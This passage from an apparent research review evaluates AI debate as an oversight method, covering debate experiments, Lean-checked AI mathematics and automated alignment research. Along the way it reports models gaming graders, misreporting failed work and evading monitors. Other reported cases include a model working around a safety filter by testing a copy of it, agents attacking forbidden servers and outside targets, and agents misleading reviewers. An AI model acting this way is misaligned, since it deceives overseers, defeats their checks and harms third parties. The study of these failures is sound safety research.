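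Bowman described the same experiments in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* and was encouraged that the judge improved even as the dishonest debater got better at winning. But he worried that human judges might have blind spots that no amount of practice removes, and said he had no good evidence about how serious these are.

Neither researcher gives a reason for stopping, because neither was planning to stop. Radhakrishnan thought the results were promising enough for Anthropic to continue, and wanted more tasks, human judges and a test with debaters that were scheming against their supervisors. Bowman wanted to move on to graduate-level science questions as soon as models were good enough to debate them. One can therefore only guess why no known Claude model came out of this work. The models could not keep up an argument for several rounds, which is good evidence that debate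 was too early. But a lab could also have decided to spend its effort elsewhere because the gain was under five percentage points, on a task where the judge had to learn from an answer key.

### Did these rewards hold up?

The labs' own reports show that models still learn to please their graders in unintended ways. Anthropic used automated summaries to inspect more than a million transcripts from the training of Opus 5 and found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the model was guessing what the grader wanted. Early users also complained that the model made confident claims, some based on data it had made up.

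Debate might discourage models from hiding doubt, at least when their answers are wrong. An opponent can easily challenge an overconfident mistake, and a model that keeps losing this way has an incentive to admit doubt. But when a confident guess happens to be right, the opponent has no error to point out, so the model might keep hiding its doubt.

Coding tasks provide cruder examples. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that apparently reran unchanged code until it got a favourable measurement, and whose notes included "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes and actively exploited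 it in 6%. Both accounts are secondhand, but they are consistent with the findings of METR and Gui that models from several companies altered tests and stole answers.

These tasks were checkable, and the opponent in a debate could probably have exposed the exploits just by showing the judge that the code had not changed between two measurements. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the same model, so it might already know the trick. But a careful programmer could also fix the test, for instance by averaging many measurements, and then no judge would be needed. A debate could do even less about a model that behaves well only because it suspects a grader is watching, since its work would contain no flaw to point out.

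OpenAI found a more alarming case of the same kind after some of its agents broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI took the hardest problems from that test, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, and planted a second copy of the string on a server that was off limits to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden server in 55.4% of attempts. OpenAI tested the finished model with its usual safeguards switched off, so the result is better evidence of what the model had learned than of what happened during training. A debate opponent with access to the command log could have pointed out the attack, but an ordinary monitor could have done so too.

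Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who observed that reward hacking can also lead to misaligned behaviour beyond the tasks where a model learns it. A lab that tolerates cheating on coding tests because the product is still useful may therefore be taking a larger risk than it seems.

The methods the labs used instead have nevertheless improved, with no known help from debate. Astra never attacked the forbidden server, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI had not trained it on such traps, but does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they occur in training. When OpenAI simulated Astra and its predecessor working on 54,218 internal coding tasks, it flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the predecessor. Anthropic's models have also become more honest about failed work. Digital Applied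 reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary of an unsuccessful coding session 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5.

Some of this improvement may be an illusion. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for the earlier model. OpenAI found that the gap in serious misbehaviour remained after it removed the cases where either model mentioned this suspicion. That is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. More explicit instructions to stay off the internet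 reduced this to 2 of 500.

OpenAI also reports that Astra's private reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, and that the model can sometimes evade monitors when told to. This is worrying for a lab that reads a model's reasoning to catch what its graders miss, and monitoring is one of the three supports in Irving's description of the labs' plans. A debate judge does not need access to that reasoning, because debaters argue in the open, but a debater could still probe the judge for weaknesses. During internal use at Anthropic, an automatic filter wrongly blocked a code change proposed by an unfinished version of Opus 5. The model ran its own copy of the filter, tried parts of the text until it found what was triggering the block, and worked around it. A debater with a copy of its judge could search for persuasive phrases in much the same way, and the opponent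 might not understand why they worked.

The substitutes seem to have been good enough for the products the labs were selling, though far from secure. Most of the clear failures occurred on checkable tasks, where better tests and penalties can deal with much of the cheating and debate has no obvious advantage. But researchers are also most likely to notice cheating on those tasks. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key that they kept out of the training, so they could see their model's maths deteriorate while the judge's approval rose. A lab that trains a model to summarise long documents or carry out open-ended research has no such key, so it can't easily tell when it should have stopped training. Human raters had already approved the "flawless" answers in ChatGPT's training data, and OpenAI found the faults only because it had a critic review those answers again.

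## Have AI systems reached tasks that people cannot judge?

The view that debate was premature depends on the claim that, until recently, people could judge the work that labs trained their models to do. Irving made a version of this claim when he said that companies trained current models mostly below human level. The claim needs checking again at the end of 2026, because AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

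It helps to sort tasks by whether AI does them better than experts and whether a program can check the result.

| | A program can check the result | No program can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do at least as well | Arithmetic word problems (2023), most coding tasks with tests (2025) | Assistant replies ranked by contractors (2022), everyday ChatGPT answers (2024) |
| AI does better than experts | Navier–Stokes (September 2026), the matrix multiplication exponent (November 2026) | No established case; alignment research is a candidate (2026) |

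Debate's inventors were mainly preparing for the bottom right cell. The lack of an established case there is weaker evidence than it seems that AI hasn't reached such tasks, because somebody has to check an AI's work to show that it has outdone the experts. If neither experts nor a program can check it, nobody can tell a brilliant research plan from a bad one that looks impressive. The famous superhuman results would therefore be checkable ones even if AI were just as far ahead on tasks that nobody can check.

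The bottom row is also a stricter test than debate needs. Rewards are unreliable when the person or model giving them can't judge the work, and labs don't have a world expert available for every output. A judge can also fall behind because there is too much to read, even if each page is easy.

### Superhuman mathematics with an exact check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time despite the fluid's internal friction. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel, proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages.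 Reading those messages at ten seconds each, forty hours a week, would take one person about three and a half years.

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so nobody had to read the proof to know that it was right. A program checks that each step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, and it rejects a false step however persuasive or dishonest the writer is.

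Debate is therefore not needed to check correctness. In the prime-counting example, Bob is useful because the judge can test only one number and needs someone to find the right one. Lean checks every step of a proof, so no opponent has to choose which step to check. Its result can also serve directly as a reward, as in RLVR. A debate would use more compute and be less reliable.

The second result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The obvious method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n grids. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969 and about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that 9/4 is achievable, and several mathematicians have since proved it in different ways. In November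 it published a proof that nothing lower is possible. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

Lean still leaves some things for people to judge, including whether the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. OpenAI's written theorem about matrices covers methods that use division, while the formal version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Maier explains that this hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions over infinite fields without changing it. But the formal version also omits the paper's exact bound for each size of matrix. For Navier–Stokes, the question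 was whether a flow driven by an outside force counts. It does, because two of the official problem's four versions allow a force.

Checking the formal statement is much less work than checking the proof. The paper on matrices is 111 pages long, whereas Maier found the file containing the formal statement short and readable. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the whole Lean proof was rebuilt and passed two separate checking programs. An expert who understands the definitions can then check the statement without a debate.

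A Lean check also doesn't show whether anybody understands the result or has noticed what is important in it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, relays a New Scientist report that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found a second major result in the matrix paper that OpenAI had not pointed out. It concerns how large a circuit must be to tell whether all the items in a list are different, a question open since the 1970s. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that another of OpenAI's proofs was correct because of the Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it.

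Rewarding a model only when a proof checker accepts its proof doesn't encourage it to write clearly or pick out the interesting part. A lab that wanted those things would need another source of reward. Debate might help, although mathematicians often disagree about what is interesting, and an opposing debater can't show that a difference in taste is an error.

Mathematics without a Lean proof is closer to what debate was meant for. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within a day because of errors. None of the three had a formal proof. Some mistakes could evidently still be found, but nobody knows how many remain. Manuscripts like these would be good for testing debate, because a judge could rule on a disputed step now and a later Lean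 proof could show which debater was right.

Better AI also makes more work checkable. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls that producing formal proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently, and Astra has now formalised a Millennium Prize proof in less than a day. As models improve, such work moves from the right column of the table to the left, which reduces the need for debate. But this works only for claims that somebody can state exactly, and nobody knows how to write "this research plan is promising" in Lean.

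### Too much work to read

Lean could confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, but not how the agents arrived at it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used OpenAI's models on closely related equations, appeared to suggest that the company's researchers or agents might have benefited from his work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped to improve its models. Someone trying to settle the matter would need the agents' messages and the training data rather than the proof.

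Long records of AI agents' work are now common, and so is code that no person has read closely. Tests help with code, but they catch only the failures their writer thought of. The volume alone makes careful review impractical. CriticGPT's reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each example. At that pace, one person would need more than 22 years to review once all the coding tasks that OpenAI simulated to test Astra, and longer if those tasks were bigger than the CriticGPT examples.

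A competent programmer could probably judge most of these tasks one at a time, without superhuman insight. The tasks are still relevant to the prematurity view, because debate is also meant to help when there is too much to check. The judge in the prime-counting game can easily assess any single number, but there are too many to go through. Finding the one bad line in a huge record is likewise a natural job for a debater.

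An ordinary monitor, which is a model that reads the record and flags anything suspicious, is also well suited to this job. Debate adds something only when the accusation is hard to assess. If an agent has deleted a test, the judge can look at the deleted test. But if a monitor alleges that an agent chose a misleading statistical method, the agent may have a good answer that the judge should hear.

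### Alignment research without an answer key

Labs hope to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is the most detailed argument that this research will include work people can't judge. Bowkis wrote it with Irving and two other colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving is one of the inventors of debate, so the paper's criticisms of the method, discussed below, come partly from someone who helped create it.

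The paper distinguishes tasks that are only fuzzy from those that are also hard to supervise, meaning that people systematically misjudge them. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down exact criteria, but people do it reliably. Much ordinary writing is similar, and Bowkis and colleagues think this is why human feedback has worked well for it. So many tasks in the right column of the table never needed debate.

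Their main example is a safety assessment that estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own. Researchers cannot safely release the model to see whether it does something terrible, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of the model's internal activity. Someone then has to decide what this evidence implies about a more capable model in real use.

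Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers find no scheming, and each had a one-in-five chance of missing it if it was there. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all miss the scheming when it is false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. An overall assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be badly overconfident, even if every paper had reported its own uncertainty correctly.

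People also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it.

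In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error if it leads a company to release a dangerous model.

The claim that AI systems have reached tasks people cannot judge is mostly a forecast. The paper acknowledges that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, and that current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning. Its historical examples show that human judgement can be poor, but they don't show that current agents already do work people cannot judge.

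Auditing Sabotage Bench (2026) provides some direct evidence. In this test, auditors look for deliberate flaws in the code of machine-learning research projects. People struggled to detect the sabotage reliably even with help from AI, and so did AI models working alone. Saboteurs choose flaws that are hard to notice, so people would probably do better at finding honest mistakes. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right about the effect of training on approval, agents' honest-looking mistakes may also become harder to notice. The people who planted the flaws understood them, so the flaws were not beyond human understanding, but the test shows that auditors may fail to find such flaws even with access to the code and help from a model.

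Even if such tasks have arrived, current forms of debate may be a poor fit for them. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, and that existing versions have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. Bob can point to a faulty deduction. But in the example of the ten papers, the mistake is in how somebody added them up, so Bob would have to explain a pattern across all ten, and the judge would have to decide how much it mattered. Debate's supporters therefore can't assume that it would help with every task people fail to judge.

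### Alignment research with benchmarks

Anthropic has tested automated alignment research on tasks that are easier to judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes using it on a small model, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring.

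The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the behaviours after up to eight hours' work each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, but the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that the best of so many noisy scores will be somewhat too high, and they don't treat the result as a direct contest between agents and researchers.

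Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they say this work was comparatively safe to automate because fixes are checked with a benchmark rather than by a fallible person. The agents' task therefore belongs mostly in the left column of the table, with the mathematics.

A benchmark is a much looser check than Lean, though. Once Lean has checked a proof, a person has to read a short definition and confirm that it is the intended one. Someone who sees a good score on a deception benchmark still has to make a fuzzy judgement about whether the model will be honest with its users.

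An earlier Anthropic experiment illustrates the difference. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that the student reached its full ability. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and that the agents then reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. But according to The Decoder, the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on production models. The score was correct for the small models in the experiment but a poor guide to whether the method would work on production models.

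Even in the benchmark study, the agents' conduct was harder to judge than their results. The study produced 1,601 records of agents at work, many too long for the reviewing model to read at once. One monitor scanned all of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 then examined those it had flagged. This process confirmed cheating in 39 records, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and a few had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such intentions in its reasoning. However, Opus 4.8 could rule out false alarms but could not find cheating the monitor had missed, so the true rate might be somewhat or much higher than 2.4%.

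### Is the gap only one of degree?

Someone who thinks debate failed can reply that none of this is new. Raters were already approving faulty ChatGPT answers in 2024, and scientists have published wrong papers for centuries. If debate helps judges find errors, it should have helped a little even when they missed only a few, and its benefit should have grown as they missed more.

This is a good objection to the strong form of the prematurity view, in which debate becomes useful only once models are superhuman. But as with the contractor comparing two emails, a small benefit may not have justified running a debate about every answer.

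Whether raters make the same mistakes also matters. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, so a lab can get better rewards just by hiring more raters. If all three miss the same errors, the vote stays at 80% however many similar raters join them. The lab then needs something that changes what the judge notices, such as a critic or a debate. Raters probably share more of their errors as tasks get harder, so a gradual increase in difficulty could fairly suddenly change which methods work.

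Shared errors were common before 2026, however. Raters have always tended to favour long, confident and flattering answers, and labs could have tried debate against those habits years ago. They used length penalties and single critiques instead. For that period, the view that debate came too early explains at most why its advantage was too small to justify using it, which is close to a mild form of the view that it failed.

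By December 2026 the prematurity view's premise still holds for mathematics and for much everyday assistance. In mathematics, AI has surpassed the experts, but a program can check its proofs, and a careful person can still judge most everyday answers. The premise no longer holds for agents' work, because they produce so much that people can review it only in small samples or through other models. It is starting to fail for alignment research, though the evidence so far is one experiment with planted flaws and a plausible argument about what comes next. The labs have not disclosed whether they reward models for safety research that no benchmark can score. If a lab does, it is already training on the kind of task debate was designed for, and can no longer leave debate out on the grounds that it is too early.

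## Does watching a debate help a weaker judge?

To test whether debate helps a judge, researchers have people or already trained models argue over questions with known answers, then count how often the judge picks the correct one. That count means little without a comparison, such as how often a judge is correct after seeing only the question and the proposed answers.

The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer without an opponent. Consultancy roughly resembles RLHF, since a chatbot that explains its answer to a rater is also making an unopposed case.

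Judges in these experiments need help either because they haven't seen a document that the debaters have read, or because they see everything but are less able than the debaters. Debate has done much better in the first case.

### Judges who haven't read the story

Most experiments with hidden information use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the first experiments with such questions, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one or two turns of argument about each one. The arguments did not make people more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

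*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success. The debaters were people who had read the story, and the judges saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. The judges had no strong opinion about the story beforehand, and Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on political questions or on questions that require far more specialist knowledge.

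Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for three rounds, quoting from a story the judge could not read. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models 76%. Without the debate or the story, the figures were 60% and 48%. Human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy and had a better sense of when they might be wrong.

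Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by sampling sixteen arguments and keeping the one a model judge rated highest. This made judges more accurate, even those who played no part in the selection. The result is encouraging for the inventors' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since the extra skill evidently helped the honest debater more than the liar.

But much of the gain probably comes from the quotations. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Comparing debate with consultancy only partly controls for the quotations. A consultant can also quote, but one who has to defend a wrong answer will pick misleading quotations.

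A judge who hasn't read the source is still realistic, because AI agents write so much. Debate may well have been ready by 2024 for work that is merely too long to read, even if few labs had much such work then.

### Judges who are less able

Researchers can easily hide a document from a judge, but it is harder to make the judge less able than the debaters. A team at New York University tried to do this by recruiting people who could not program and asking them which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while models argued for the right answer or the wrong one. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team dropped the project in that form after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

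An experiment like this needs a debater that can argue persuasively for a false answer, and models trained to be helpful did this poorly. That is fairly direct evidence that the experiment came too early. It is weaker evidence about debate as a method, because in real training a debater mostly has to defend mistakes it has actually made, and these are likely to be more persuasive than an assigned falsehood about an easy question.

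Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When a text was hidden from the judges, those who saw a debate did better than those who answered the question alone, but results were mixed on other tasks. Stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate.

The comparison with consultancy makes debate look better than it should here. The consultant had to argue for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time, and a judge who hears only the consultant is easy to mislead. A lab would not normally order its model to defend answers it thinks are wrong, so open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer, is a fairer baseline. As of the summer of 2024, this literature showed a clear benefit from debate where the judge lacked a document, but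 no consistent benefit over a plain grader where the judge lacked only ability. On that evidence, it was reasonable to leave debate out of training.

In a February 2026 study, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research let participants choose their own positions, and the results were mostly negative. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the answers did at least as well as judges who read either kind of argument. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading a debate strengthened this tendency.

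### When a critic helped

Three months later, the same researchers and Naman Goyal reported better results with a different format. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree, and the two then speak for two rounds. A weaker judge from the same model family sees the whole problem and exchange, then decides whether the solution is correct.

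For code, Elasky and colleagues used 976 problems from programming contests, where a solution must pass hidden tests. For logic, they used ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and produce the exact result for a new grid. The judge was sometimes much weaker than the debaters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

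Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time without being able to tell good from bad. The researchers therefore used a score called macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", precision P is the share of the judge's uses of the label that were right, and recall R is the share of solutions deserving the label that got it. The score for one label is

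F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average for the two labels. The judge that approves everything gets 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
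| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

With the first three pairs of models, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1). With the last two, it made no measurable difference, though the samples were large enough to detect a gain of more than about three to five points. On code, adding a second consultant did not eliminate debate's advantage, so the extra computation in a debate doesn't explain it. The size of the advantage is less certain, because a simpler judge prompt cut it from 14 points to 7.3 for the large Qwen pair by improving the consultancy judge.

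The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that advantage was not enough for debate to work, since all five debating models had it, including the two whose judges gained nothing. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying solutions than its judge was alone, and the critic in the small Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better, so those judges had almost nothing to learn from their critics.

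The judge also had to check the criticism for itself. For example, a critic might name an input on which a computer program fails, and the judge can work through that input by hand. Elasky and colleagues sampled correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had done some checking of its own. In the three successful pairs, it had done so in 78% to 100% of the sampled verdicts in every format. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, because it mostly summarised the criticism instead.

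The experiment covered only five pairs, and the same two lacked both the critic's lead and the judge's diligence, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis, but their further test on the same code transcripts supports it. They replaced the large Qwen pair's judge with a model as big as the debaters. The score after a debate hardly changed, but the score after a consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3.3.

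The advantage was larger when the judge was further behind, which is what one would expect if debate was merely early. The smaller judge with a single critique (0.846) even did better than the larger judge with only the solution (0.801). But having a weaker judge isn't enough by itself. The small Qwen judge was also weaker than its debaters, and its critic had no advantage to pass on.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics and found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of subject and model pair. The two gains in maths were 2.5 and 5.0 percentage points of plain accuracy, compared with 7.6 to 10.9 in code and logic. For the gpt-oss pair in maths, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant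 had talked the judge into mistakes. A lab choosing a reward would care much more about how debate compares with showing the judge only the solution.

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate gave little to no benefit over a lone judge on a fuzzier task, spotting sabotaged AI research.

### Is the judge only repeating the critic?

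With each of the three successful pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. The judge may have checked the criticism and usually agreed, or it may have adopted the critic's opinion without checking. The June results suggest the latter. The large Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is due to question difficulty, since a good critic tends to fail on hard questions. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping", although the prompt told them to verify. Their earlier finding of high rates of checking doesn't rule this out, because it covered only correct verdicts.

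If the judge adds nothing, a lab could drop it and use the critic's verdict as the reward. That would save compute, but the weak judge is there to catch a critic that is mistaken or deceptive. A judge that is right in about half of the cases where its critic is wrong provides little protection.

These critics also had no reason to lie, because they could agree with the proposer and were not rewarded for winning. Julian Michael, commenting on the June post, thought that this was not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grader with extra steps around it. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was not adversarial, and said they wanted to train models both this way and in a zero-sum contest. So far, they have shown that a weak judge benefits from a second opinion from a more discerning model, much as OpenAI had already found with CriticGPT and human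 reviewers.

### One critique and no reply

The last two columns of the table are nearly the same. With the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it read the rebuttals. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. This favours the simpler arrangement that OpenAI used with CriticGPT. It also supports the failure view, since a lab that can get the whole gain from one critique has no reason to run a debate.

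The replies may have helped so little because the critics mostly erred by approving bad solutions and seldom invented flaws in good ones, which left a proposer few false accusations to answer. CriticGPT, by contrast, often invented bugs, and rewarding a critic for winning would give it more incentive to do so. Replies might then help much more. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to finished models and note that later speeches could still be useful in training, for example by giving a model more varied arguments to learn from.

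The debaters in these experiments also argue in ordinary prose, without the prime-counting game's rule that forces them to break a claim into smaller and smaller parts. A debater who is losing one point can easily change the subject, which may be another reason why extra turns add little. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of such free-form debate in a separate paper, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Experiments with free-form debate can't show how well more structured versions would work.

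### People changed their minds more usefully than models did

Carro and colleagues tested judges whose existing beliefs could affect their answers. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. A person who thinks these aircraft never existed will tend to accept the false statement that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

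People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they watched a debate. In a separate group that talked to a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Debate clearly helped somewhat, but chance is 50%, so it took people from below chance to slightly above it. The debate group also started ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct.

A lab could get better labels from the same people by using only their most confident verdicts. In a larger sample, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, so a lab that rewarded models on these alone would discard nearly three quarters of its expensive human judgments. With several people's votes combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

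Model judges were much less consistent. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told some judges to hold a true or a false belief about the subject. Debate then made Sonnet 4's answers slightly more likely to match whichever belief it was assigned. With the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The prompt told these judges to answer from an assigned point of view but also to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough, so the drop may have as much to do with following instructions as with weighing evidence.

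The paper's title is a little too sweeping, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did improve significantly after receiving assigned beliefs. Results for model judges were also more favourable in an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people have strong opinions. According to Carro and colleagues, debate beat consultancy in that experiment, and models playing the part of particular people were more accurate than the human judges.

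Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge facts the judge doesn't have. The model judges had probably seen the facts in training, while most of the human judges had not. If this is right, debate helped the human judges more by filling a gap in knowledge, as it did in the hidden-story experiments, than by making up for weaker reasoning, even though nothing was hidden from them. It would also explain much of the disagreement between studies. A lab that used a slightly older model to judge debates between today's models would be closer to the case where debate helped least.

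### Blind spots that the judge can't see

Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards whatever the judge reliably gets wrong. Random errors are a smaller problem because they are harder to target. Suppose a judge always takes a precise figure as a sign of expertise. A debater with a weak case could then move the dispute to a point where precise but irrelevant figures are available. The honest opponent can object, but the same judge has to assess the objection.

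Voudouris's point comes from a theoretical analysis, not an experiment, but supporters of debate take the danger seriously. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weakness of the method and notes that Anthropic's research agenda does too.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, but warns that a vote among jurors who share a bias can make matters worse. Carro and colleagues found roughly this in panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4. Jurors in a correct minority gave in to the majority during discussion 16.5% of the time, while jurors in a wrong minority did so only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the truth. A lab that builds a jury from copies of one model would therefore get few of the benefits of a jury.

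The debaters in all these experiments had little information about their judge's habits, except for the debaters Khan and colleagues selected for persuasiveness. A model trained against one judge would learn that judge's habits, so the danger is probably greater than the accuracy figures suggest.

### What happens as the gap widens

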